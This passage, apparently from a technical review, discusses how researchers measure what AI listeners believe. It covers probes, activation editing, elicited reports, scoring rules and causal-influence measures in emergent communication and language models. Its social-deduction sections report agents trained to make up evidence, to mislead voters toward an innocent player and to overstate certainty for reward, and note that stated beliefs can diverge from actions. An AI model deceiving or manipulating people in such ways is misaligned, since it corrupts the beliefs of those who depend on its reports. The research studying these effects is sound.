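Similar representations appear in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with hidden states. For every sequence, they calculated the exact belief about the current hidden state, then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to that belief. For one process with three hidden states, the exact beliefs form a fractal when plotted. The decoded beliefs reproduced this fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest.

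In a second process, several different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently, which shows that a network can encode differences in belief that don't affect its next output. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined activations from all the layers, so a probe of the last layer would have missed it.

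### Language World Models

Another approach is to build a listener whose beliefs are easier to inspect. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2019) does this for a game on a small grid. The speaker sees the whole map, while the listener sees only one pixel in each direction. The path forks into two corridors, one of which contains a flag, and the listener has time to explore only one corridor. Without communication, it finds the flag about half the time.

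The listener, which contains a Language World Model, has three parts:

1. A vision network compresses the current view into a short code.
2. A belief network combines this code with the message to produce a belief code, from which it learns to predict what the listener will see later in the game. The belief code stays in memory until another message arrives.
3. A controller chooses moves using the current view and the belief code.

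The decoder that reconstructs the listener's views can also turn the belief code into an image. After training, the images showed the flag in a corridor, and the corridor depended on the message. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky followed one message through training. The early images showed only the general look of the game, and the flag first appeared in the right-hand corridor at 25,000 steps.

The listener's success was more modest. In the smaller version of the game, the listener did better than one without communication, but only about as well as a simpler one that received messages directly. Another listener, with a standard recurrent memory, did no better than chance. Performance fell sharply when the flag was farther away, although Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky say their model is most useful on longer routes.

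The belief network never sees the speaker's map, so it must learn what a message means from what the listener sees afterwards. This works only if the speaker is trustworthy and sends information that helps with the task, so that the things it describes tend to appear on successful routes. Objects must also stay in place, because if the flag moved after the message, a later view of it would be misleading evidence about what the speaker had seen. The maps also need to vary. Here only the flag's position changed, so the images included the whole corridor and not just the flag.

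The images are also ambiguous as evidence of belief, because they predict what the listener will see, which depends on where it goes. If the listener treats a message as the command "go left", it will soon see the left corridor, so the image will show that corridor. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky acknowledge that their game does not require a distinction between "go left" and "the flag is down the left corridor". Separating the two would require a game in which the listener sometimes has a reason to avoid the flag.

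### An explicit record of what phrases mean

Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, proposes a listener that keeps a human-readable record of three sets of pairings between phrases and objects: those it has accepted, those still possible, and those it has ruled out. The proposal draws on dynamic semantics, a theory in which the meaning of an utterance is the change it makes to the context.

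If a new phrase fits several objects, they all remain possible, and later phrases can narrow them down. If it fits only one, the listener accepts the pairing. In Bingham's example with four figures, "lady facing right diamond head" fits two of them and "pointy feet" then fits only one.

This record is much easier to audit than a vector, but it contains no probabilities. After the sloppy speaker in the coin game sends A, "left" and "right" are both still possible, as they were before. The listener also never withdraws a pairing it has accepted, so it cannot correct a mistaken one.

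Bingham tested the system on recorded games in which people described abstract silhouettes made from tangram pieces. For each description, the system searched the web for images and compared them with the game's 12 silhouettes. The correct silhouette was among its top five choices 83.56 per cent of the time. But some searches returned pictures of the target itself. When Bingham filtered out images that looked too much like the silhouettes, the figure fell to 67.8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for five random choices. After filtering, the system's first choice was right 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 to 80 per cent for people.

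These scores are for single descriptions, so they mainly test the image matching rather than how well the record develops over several turns. The system only listened, and only to English, so the test does not show how such a record would work for an invented code.

### Information that a listener does not use

The main objection to probes is that they can succeed even when the listener has no corresponding belief. The listener's memory may contain information that never affects its actions, or the probe itself may compute what it appears to decode.

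Both problems can occur in the coin game. Imagine a listener whose memory stores the lamp and the symbol separately, and which ignores the symbol when it chooses a box. A multiplies the odds of "left" by 3 (0.9 / 0.3) in any context, which becomes an addition in logarithms:

log(odds after A) = log(odds before A) + log 3

A linear probe can do this addition, so it would output exactly the ideal-listener belief in every context, even though the listener's network never combined the symbol with the lamp.

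Analysts often use simple probes as a precaution, since a large network could work out almost anything from stored inputs. As the example shows, even a linear probe can sometimes compute the answer itself. Another precaution is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The analyst gives each type of input a random but fixed label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does well, it can memorise arbitrary answers, so its success on the real task is weak evidence that the listener holds the belief. Control tasks are less useful against the coin-game probe because it succeeds by adding two stored facts rather than memorising answers.

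Shai and colleagues ran a related check in which they shuffled the exact beliefs so that each one belonged to the wrong sequence. The linear map then gave nearly the same average belief for every input, which showed that their method could not produce the fractal from arbitrary data.

Probing an untrained network also helps, as *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) does with a transformer. If an untrained listener carries the lamp and the symbol forward in its memory, a probe may decode the ideal belief from it too. Equal scores before and after training would suggest that training had not created the belief. A better score after training would still not prove that the listener uses the information the probe decodes.

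### Editing the decoded belief

To test whether a listener uses a decoded belief, researchers can edit the activations that encode it and check whether the listener's actions change to match. Replacing the message would show only that the message affects the listener's choice, not that this particular representation does.

In the coin game, the analyst could let the listener receive A with the lamp dark, then shift its memory until the probe's output for "left" falls from 0.75 to 0.1. A listener that uses the belief should then open the right box. A more demanding test also offers the listener the guaranteed 0.8 of a point for leaving both boxes shut. Raising the decoded belief from 0.75 to 0.78 should not change an ideal listener's choice, but raising it to 0.9 should make it reject the offer and open the left box. A random shift of the same size in the listener's memory should have little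 effect.

Most of the recent evidence on such edits comes from language models and other transformers, whose beliefs come from text or symbol sequences rather than invented messages. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which one the user preferred. An exact Bayesian assistant can use this feedback to update its belief about how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

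The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2 9B, one trained further on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and the other on the users' actual choices. Their probes predicted a whole distribution for each preference. To edit a belief, they averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the Bayesian assistant strongly believed that the user had a certain preference, and blended this average into the activations for a different user.

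| Measure | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the Bayesian assistant's | 84% | 69% |
| KL divergence between the exact and decoded beliefs before the last round | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to an edited belief (chance is 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Matches when an exact calculation uses the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The third row gives equal weight to cases where the edit should change the recommendation and cases where it should not. Random edits of the same size barely changed the first model's answers. The second model's activations also contained information about the user's preferences, but editing that information had almost no effect. An exact calculation from this model's decoded beliefs matched the Bayesian assistant nine percentage points more often than the model itself did, so the model did not fully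 use the information in its activations.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edit may have missed some of the places where the network stores the belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to edit eight layers and 33 text positions at once, and editing a single layer at a single position had no effect even in the first model. In that model's upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but edits no longer steered the recommendation. So a belief can be decodable in several places but affect the output from only some of them.

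Successful edits can also be misleading. If the activations that represent "the coin is on the left" overlap with those that represent "open the left box", an edit might change the action directly rather than through the belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) raises this problem for language models, because a belief about hidden states also determines the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). To address it, the researchers edited beliefs in a direction that should not change that prediction, and found that the edits still had a distinctive effect on the model's internal representations.

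Checking several consequences of the belief can also rule out a direct effect on one output. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) does this for beliefs about a hidden cause with several possible effects. Moving a transformer's activations along the direction that represents the belief changed its joint predictions for effects it had not yet observed, as Bayes' rule requires. An edit that only made one answer more likely would probably not do this.

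In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned to predict sequences produced by interacting agents, and represented each agent's belief separately. The researchers replaced these representations with ones from a different sequence. The network's predictions were then almost as close to the correct Bayesian predictions for that sequence as its unedited predictions had been for the original. Blending the old and new representations produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network uses degrees of belief.

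Edits can also reveal how a network stores a belief. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believed a container held. They were thus studying beliefs the model attributed to the characters, not its own. In one example, the answer was "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. Copying late-layer activations from the second story into the first changed the model's answer to "tea", while copying activations from earlier layers changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories.

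Prakash and colleagues had predicted this result. They proposed that the earlier layers store where the answer appears in the story, and that the model looks up the drink later. The copied activations pointed to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. A probe that detects only the names of drinks could miss a belief stored in this form, even though that belief determines the answer.

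## Asking the listener what it believes

Researchers can also ask a listener what it believes, using the same question just before and just after a message arrives, and record how the distribution of answers changes. This is called elicitation. In the two-box coin game, the question would be "Where is the coin?"

The question's wording and permitted answers have to stay the same before and after the message, or a change in the listener's answer might come from the question. Asking twice with no message in between shows how much the answers drift on their own. The answers should also be Bayes plausible, meaning that the later ones should average to the earlier one.

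Researchers can get a distribution from a network by reading the probability it gives to each permitted answer, by asking many times and counting the answers, or by asking it to state a probability. These methods can give different results. A language model might write "70 per cent" when asked how likely "left" is, yet answer "left" in 95 out of 100 samples.

### The logarithmic scoring rule

A person may have reasons to misreport a belief, so experimenters often pay people by a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report earns the most on average. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the person reports a probability q(s) for every state s. If the true state is s, the payment is log q(s), plus a fixed sum if the experimenter wants payments to be positive.

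Suppose the forecaster's true belief is p. The expected payment for reporting q is then Σ p(s) · log q(s), and an honest report would earn Σ p(s) · log p(s). The difference is

Σ p(s) · log p(s) − Σ p(s) · log q(s) = Σ p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)] = D(p ‖ q)

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a dishonest report lowers the listener's average payoff by the KL divergence from the true belief to the report, which is positive whenever the two differ.

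Not every plausible rule has this property. A linear rule, which pays the probability that the forecaster gave to the true state, rewards exaggeration. Here are the expected payments for a forecaster who believes "left" with probability 0.75:

| Reported probability of "left" | Logarithmic rule (bits) | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.81 | 0.625 |
| 0.99 | −1.67 | 0.745 |
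| 1.00 | −∞ | 0.75 |

The proof assumes a forecaster who already has a belief and wants the payment. A network that starts with random weights has no such belief or desire. Researchers can train it to minimise log loss, −log q(s), and its answers will then move towards the true frequencies. After A with the lamp dark, a well-trained network would answer 0.75. Its answers would be calibrated for games like those in training, but the rule does not guarantee that they stay calibrated in unfamiliar games. It also does not guarantee that the network uses the same number when it chooses a box.

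Most listeners in emergent communication have no output for answering questions, so researchers would have to add one. They could train only the new output, which would make it a probe, or train the whole network, which may create the belief they meant to measure.

Language models can already answer questions, but telling a model that it will be scored does not reward it as a payment would. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, with and without a statement that the answer would be scored by squared error (another proper rule). The statement changed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking again did, but it changed those of Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout considerably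 more.

### Surveys between messages in Among Us

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used elicitation both to measure belief change and to train agents to communicate. The agents play a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms, and each player sees only what happens in its own room. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the imposter, who tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, each player speaks twice in a discussion and then votes.

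Before the discussion and after each message, the researchers ask every living crewmate whom it would vote for if the vote took place now. Each possible vote is a single token, so they can read a probability distribution over suspects from the language model's output. The crewmates use RWKV, a recurrent network with 1.5 billion parameters. Because it is recurrent, it takes little compute to run on game histories of tens of thousands of tokens.

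The survey answers feed into two training signals. Let z be the true imposter and h the history that a crewmate has observed. The listening loss is

L = −log P(z | h)

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. For the speaking reward, let B be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true imposter:

B = Σ P_k(z | h_k)

where k runs over the living crewmates. A crewmate who has just spoken receives B after the message minus B before it. If three crewmates gave the imposter probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 before the message and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 after it, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. If another crewmate then repeats the same evidence, it will probably earn little, because the listeners have already taken the evidence into account.

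The full training objective adds these signals to the ordinary game rewards, which are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a bonus for finishing tasks. It also penalises crewmates whose text differs too much from the original model's.

Sarkar and colleagues tested crewmates trained with different parts of this objective on a grid of four rooms, against an imposter trained only with the listening loss. The original RWKV model and a version with seven billion parameters each won fewer than 20 per cent of games. Crewmates trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won far more games but still could not identify imposters. Even when they started from a model that could already identify imposters, they soon lost the ability and voted for every player with equal probability. Crewmates can vote correctly and still lose the game, so they learned little about voting from the final result.

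Adding the listening loss sharply increased the win rate, and also adding the speaking reward brought it to twice that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Crewmates trained only to listen better already shared their suspicions in discussion, so most of the gain came from teaching agents to interpret evidence rather than from rewarding them for changing others' beliefs.

The researchers then trained imposters and crewmates against each other over several rounds. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent, depending on the run.

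### Codes and inventions

Training failed in several ways before the researchers settled on this method. When the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak, the agents' messages became random tokens and the agents stopped improving. The agents also began to use game-action tokens in conversation, which the researchers corrected by also training the agents to predict their next observations.

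When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking. Then only the imposter spoke, and the crewmates voted it out. In other runs, the crewmates all stayed in the starting room, where they could witness the murder or vote out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but would have failed against an imposter who knew about them. To prevent them, the researchers kept one crewmate's policy fixed so that it could not join a new convention.

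The silent crewmates had invented a code in which speaking meant "I am the imposter". Surveying the crewmates would show that the imposter's message made them more certain, and correctly so, but not that its words were irrelevant. To find that out, a researcher would have to change the words and survey the crewmates again.

The final crewmates often made useful statements, such as naming a player who was leaving the room with the body. But they also made up evidence and said whatever would convince the others. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that small models may be bad at recalling what they saw. The speaking reward may also encourage overstatement, because it adds up the listeners' probabilities rather than their logarithms and is therefore linear in their beliefs.

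Suppose a crewmate is 60 per cent sure that Green is the imposter and 40 per cent sure that it is Blue. If it passes on this belief, the expected probability that each listener gives to the true imposter is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it convinces the listeners that Green is certainly guilty, this rises to 0.6, so the speaker gains by sounding certain. With a logarithmic reward, passing on the honest belief would score −0.97 bits and false certainty −∞.

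The listening loss partly counteracts this. Listeners who find that confident accusations are right only 60 per cent of the time will learn to discount them. But if speakers sound equally confident when they are 90 per cent sure, listeners can no longer tell strong suspicions from weak ones.

The sum also includes the speaker's own belief, although the researchers say the reward is for influencing other crewmates. Writing "The imposter is Green" may make a language model more likely to vote for Green, so a speaker could get part of its reward by persuading itself.

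Belief change measures useful information here only because the imposter's identity is known. The researchers trained imposters on the same speaking reward with its sign reversed, which taught them to make crewmates' beliefs less accurate. These imposters learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse others in return, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them.

### Correct suspicions and changed votes

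Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, separate listening and speaking skills more fully. They study several games, mainly Werewolf, in which players try to vote out hidden wolves, and Avalon, in which two hidden teams vote on who goes on missions. Like Sarkar and colleagues, they found that rewarding only wins gave poor results. The average reward in Werewolf reached 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38.

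One way to measure "social reading" is to ask an agent to state its beliefs about hidden roles and compare the answer with the truth. For a set of suspected wolves, the score is F1, which is high only if most of the suspects are wolves and most of the wolves are suspected. Rewarding accurate beliefs directly raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. The improvement was greater when the model had more evidence. Training raised its F1 score from 0.42 to 0.53 when it was tested after one day of discussion in the game, and from 0.34 to 0.75 when it was tested after three.

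Like a probe's accuracy, these scores don't measure how strong a belief is. A message that raised an agent's confidence in the same suspect from 51 to 99 per cent would appear to have no effect.

"Social influence" concerns what other players do. In one Avalon experiment, the other agents voted on a proposed team before and after hearing the trained agent's message. The experiment thus elicited votes instead of probabilities. The reward depended on whether the final vote had the intended result and on how many votes moved towards it. For five models, training increased the rate of intended results by 10.6 to 21.3 per cent.

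Players can change their votes without changing their beliefs about who is on which team, for example by going along with the majority. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show whether agents succeed through evidence, repetition, confidence or a weakness of a particular model.

In another experiment, the intended belief was false. The trained agent played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. It chose an innocent player as a target and earned a reward when others voted for that player. With DeepSeek-7B as the agent, it succeeded 28.7 per cent more often by the end of training, and the werewolf's team won 48 per cent more often. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward for persuasion can increase an agent's influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate.

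An agent that tries to influence other players without reading them accurately can also harm its own side. When the researchers changed only the instructions given to Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, its side won 21 per cent of Werewolf games with no special instructions, 30 per cent when the model had to state its beliefs about roles, 12 per cent when it had to plan how to influence others, and 34 per cent when it had to do both.

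The researchers then trained all the players on one side together, with rewards for both skills but none for winning. Win rates rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75 per cent in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained side won between 72 and 96 per cent of games against nine opponent models. Unlike the imposters in Among Us, these opponents were not learning to defeat the side they played against.

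Blinded raters also preferred the trained players, giving their games an average of 2.52 out of 5 for overall value, compared with 1.43 for untrained players. The paper describes the raters as people, but one passage implies that the model Qwen3.7-Plus supplied some of the ratings. It also calls one of its training curves a placeholder, so its exact figures may change.

### Asking without changing the game

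Asking listeners what they believe can change what they do next. Yamin and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened with people. A recurrent network has the same problem because it updates its memory whenever it reads text, including a survey question. The survey in Among Us doesn't affect the rules or the score, but it can still change later play unless the researchers restore each agent's memory after the survey.

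The simplest remedy is to copy the listener's complete state, question the copy, and let the original continue. With language models, researchers can put the same information in two separate conversations, then ask for a belief in one and a decision in the other, as Yamin and colleagues do.

When models reason at length before answering, asking in a separate conversation may also fail because a fresh copy can reach a different belief from the one behind the original's decision. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had produced. Researchers should therefore copy the model after it has reasoned but before it acts, and ask the copy.

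### Whether reports fit together

If reported beliefs change for the right reasons, the changes should follow Bayes' rule. In the coin game, message A should always add log 3 to the log odds of "left". The Bayesian coherence coefficient measures the correlation between the changes in a model's log odds and those that Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger and more capable models tended to score higher.

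In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), the coefficient fell as games went on, both for the beliefs that models reported and for the beliefs that probes decoded from the models. A correlation also does not detect errors of scale, so a listener whose log odds always changed by half the correct amount could still score 1.

A listener's reports on different questions can also conflict. If it gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.5 when asked about each separately, someone could sell it a bet on each at those prices, collect 1.1 points and pay out only 1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests stock-market forecasts this way. Bets against the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1 per cent of the stake in 48 of 100 cases, and at least 1 per cent in six. These inconsistencies are small, but too large to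 be caused by rounding.

A listener can report coherent beliefs that have little to do with its choices. Yamin and colleagues found that the models with the most coherent stated probabilities were not necessarily those whose probabilities best explained their decisions.

### Whether choices follow reports

Suppose a coin-game listener reports 0.75 for "left" after every A, but in those rounds it opens the left box more often when the coin is on the left. Its choices then contain information about the coin that its reports don't, so the reports can't be its full belief.

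Yamin and colleagues test this by requiring that the action give no information about the true state beyond what the reported belief gives. They also require that choices shift towards actions that are better in a given state as the reported probability of that state rises. Neither test requires knowing how much the model values each outcome.

The researchers applied both tests to four medical diagnosis tasks and four models or settings. All 16 combinations failed the first test to some degree, but only one clearly failed the second. On the first test, adding Llama 4 Scout's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average, compared with 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The researchers acknowledge that passing both tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

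Smolin and Wilder obtained more favourable results with newer models. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, social science experiments and recorded games of Werewolf. In the Werewolf cases, the model read what one villager had seen and heard. They then asked it how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf and, separately, whether it would vote that player out. For each case, they estimated a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and tested how well it predicted the answers they had held back.

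For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power that researchers could get from all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above a third, so it should lead to the same choices as an instruction to act above that threshold. But weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra showed few such effects.

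Sobotka and colleagues found a larger gap in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played a version of poker, simple games against opponents with hidden strategies, and The Chameleon, in which one player must hide that it doesn't know a secret word. In four of five tasks, linear probes recovered hidden facts about the game more accurately than the models reported them. In the simple games, choosing the best response to the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the models' own play about 95 per cent of the time. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated. When the researchers wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot, but their payoffs did not consistently improve.

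These findings are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether beliefs predict choices, not whether the choices are good. A listener that always opened the right-hand box after reporting "left" would usually lose, but its choices would be perfectly predictable from its reports.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases that come close to this. An agent based on gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In each case, when asked, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction, but it still chose to move that way. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and do not say how often this happens.

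## Inferring beliefs from what the listener does

Most agents that invent their own signals cannot answer questions, but they all take actions, so researchers can change a message, hold everything else fixed and see whether the listener acts differently. If it does, the message had an effect, but researchers need further experiments to find out whether that effect came through a belief.

### Positive signalling and positive listening

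Lowe and colleagues set two conditions for communication. The speaker's message must correlate with what it observes or intends to do, and the listener must update its belief or alter its behaviour in response. They then define the two conditions formally:

- An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically dependent on its observations or on its actions.
- An agent shows positive listening if there is at least one message m for which ‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0. Here π(o, m) is the agent's behaviour when it observes o and receives m, 0 is a message made up entirely of zeros, and the bars measure how far apart the expected courses of the game are.

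The informal condition mentions belief, but the formal definition tests only behaviour. A listener that becomes more confident but acts as before does not meet the formal definition.

The all-zero message is also a questionable baseline. Lowe and colleagues warn against testing for communication by switching off a trained agent's channel, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, even when the missing messages contained nothing useful. Lazaridou and Baroni add that the channel may have helped the agents simply by giving their networks extra capacity during learning. The first problem also affects the definition of positive listening, since a listener that has never received zeros may react to them oddly. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) offers a stricter version, "positive listening with sensitivity", which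 requires the listener's action after one message to differ from its action after at least s other messages, where the researcher chooses s.

### Three measures of communication

Speaker consistency measures positive signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message m and the same agent's next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))]

The sum runs over all actions and messages, and the probabilities are frequencies from many games. The score is zero if the speaker's messages give no information about what it does next.

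Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, except that a is the listener's next action. It is meant to measure positive listening, but it can miss a listener that relies on every message. Lowe and colleagues show this with a game whose payoffs change at random. In a simpler version, two agents score by choosing the same action in half the rounds and different actions in the other half. Both agents know which kind of round it is, and the speaker truthfully announces its action, which is 1 or 2 equally often.

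| Announcement | Listener's best action when matching pays | Listener's best action when differing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each combination of an announcement and the action that follows it occurs in a quarter of all rounds. Every term in the formula therefore contains log [0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5)], which is log 1, so the total is zero.

The causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids this error by keeping the rounds separate. For each round, the researcher gives the listener every possible message while its context c stays fixed, and records the probability of each action. The score is

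CIC = average over rounds of Σ P(m) · P(a | m, c) · log [P(a | m, c) / P(a | c)]

where the sum runs over actions and messages, and P(a | c) is the listener's average behaviour across the messages. In the matching game, the score is 1 bit in every round.

### Messages that predict actions without informing anyone

Lowe and colleagues applied these measures to pairs of small networks playing matrix games. In the smallest version, each agent picks one of two actions and has its own payoff table, which gives its reward for each pair of actions. Both agents see both tables, exchange messages, and then act at the same time. Their interests overlap only partly.

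When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents never learned to communicate. When the researchers drew new payoffs for every round, the messages began to predict the speaker's actions, and an observer could easily have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans. To test this, the researchers trained other pairs whose messages they scrambled, replacing each one with a random message before delivery. Nothing the speaker sent could then affect the listener. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

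| Training condition | 2×2 payoffs | 4×4 payoffs | 8×8 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output not trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. Each agent used one network for both actions and messages, with a separate output layer for each. To choose good actions, the shared part of the network had to sort situations by the best action. A message layer that takes the sorted result as input will tend to produce different messages for different actions, even if its weights are random. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network for messages, most of the relationship between messages and actions disappeared.

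The causal influence scores confirmed that listeners were ignoring the messages. In 2×2 games, the average was 1.408, compared with a floor of 1.386 for a listener that ignores messages. The published formula gives such a listener a score of zero, but the reported floors for the three sizes of game are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of the numbers of available messages (4, 6 and 10). The scores therefore appear to include a constant, so the actual influence is the excess over the floor. This excess is about 0.02 nats in 2×2 games, where the maximum for two actions is 0.69, and close to zero in the larger games.

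The listeners may have had good reason to ignore the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, and these did about as well without the agent's message as with it, because the payoff tables were enough to predict the action. A prior based on those tables was therefore nearly as accurate as the posterior, so even an ideal listener would probably have learned little from the messages.

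Lowe and colleagues suspect that such false signals could arise wherever actions and messages share layers, but they do not claim that the signals are common. They found the same pattern with a different training algorithm and agents that remembered the previous five rounds.

### Training agents for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) also used causal influence in training. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they rewarded agents for changing what others do. For a message m, the reward is D(P(a | m, c) ‖ P(a | c)), the KL divergence from the listener's behaviour after m to its average behaviour across the messages the speaker could have sent. The average of this reward over messages equals the causal influence in that round.

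The agents gathered apples in two games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In the first experiment they had no message channel, and the influence reward applied to ordinary actions. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple the neighbour couldn't see.

In the second experiment, the agents could send symbols. For most of training, agents rewarded for influential messages earned more as a group than agents whose messages were trained only on the game's reward. In one game, training the messages on influence alone gave the best results.

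Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful to the listener. The listener is rewarded only by the game, so it will learn to ignore messages that don't help. Across 100 training conditions, they found that the agents most influenced by messages also tended to get more reward. They add that this may depend on repeated interaction, because a speaker that won't meet the listener again can mislead it without losing later influence.

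Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewarding the speaker for influence did not help in their games. For a fixed listener, the most influential policy may be to send the same striking message every time, whatever the speaker sees. They therefore tried two other incentives:

- A signalling loss encourages the speaker to use all its symbols about equally often overall, but to choose among them fairly predictably in any given situation.
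- A listening loss encourages the listener to act differently from how it would act without messages. It adds up, over all actions, the absolute difference between the action's probability with messages and its estimated probability without them.

They tested these incentives in two games. In one, each agent saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to name the sum. In the other, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but only its partner could reach it. The table gives the share of 50 training runs in which useful communication emerged, judged by the final reward.

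| Added incentive | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling loss | 98% | 84% |
| Both losses | 100% | 94% |

With a reward for influence, the share in the digit game was still zero, and the average reward in Treasure Hunt did not improve significantly.

Eccles and colleagues also checked that the Treasure Hunt listener was responding to particular symbols. In a typical successful run, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 per cent of the time when the speaker sent a certain symbol, so an ideal listener could infer that probability from the symbol. When the researchers replaced all later messages with this symbol, the actual listener reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 steps normally. This shows that the listener acted on the symbol, but not how confident it was about the treasure's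 location.

Once researchers train a listener to score well on a listening measure, the score is weaker evidence of communication. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of making actions depend on messages are unhelpful, especially before the speaker has developed a good code. A listener could minimize the listening loss by reacting to noise. They intended their losses only to get agents to start using the channel, after which the game's reward could shape the code.

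*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the signalling and listening incentives to messages made of real numbers. The speaking reward in Among Us applies a similar idea to listeners' reported beliefs rather than to their actions.

### Influence compared with belief change

Replacing actions with hidden states in the causal influence formula gives the average KL divergence between the listener's beliefs after and before a message. This quantity can differ greatly from causal influence. The table below gives both for an ideal listener in the two-box coin game with the sloppy speaker. The last row adds a brighter lamp that shines over the correct box 95 per cent of the time.

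| Lamp | Box opened after A | Box opened after B | Causal influence (bits) | Average belief change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Left | Right | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Over the left box | Left | Right | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Bright, over the left box | Left | Left | 0 | 0.07 |

Influence is larger than belief change in the first two rows because a moderate change in belief can completely reverse a choice. With the bright lamp, the belief in "left" is 0.98 after A and 0.73 after B. The listener opens the left box either way, so the influence score is zero.

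A listener can also react strongly to messages that give it no information. If the speaker's symbols were random but the listener still opened the left box after A and the right box after B, causal influence would be high even though an ideal listener's belief would not change.

### Reports and commands

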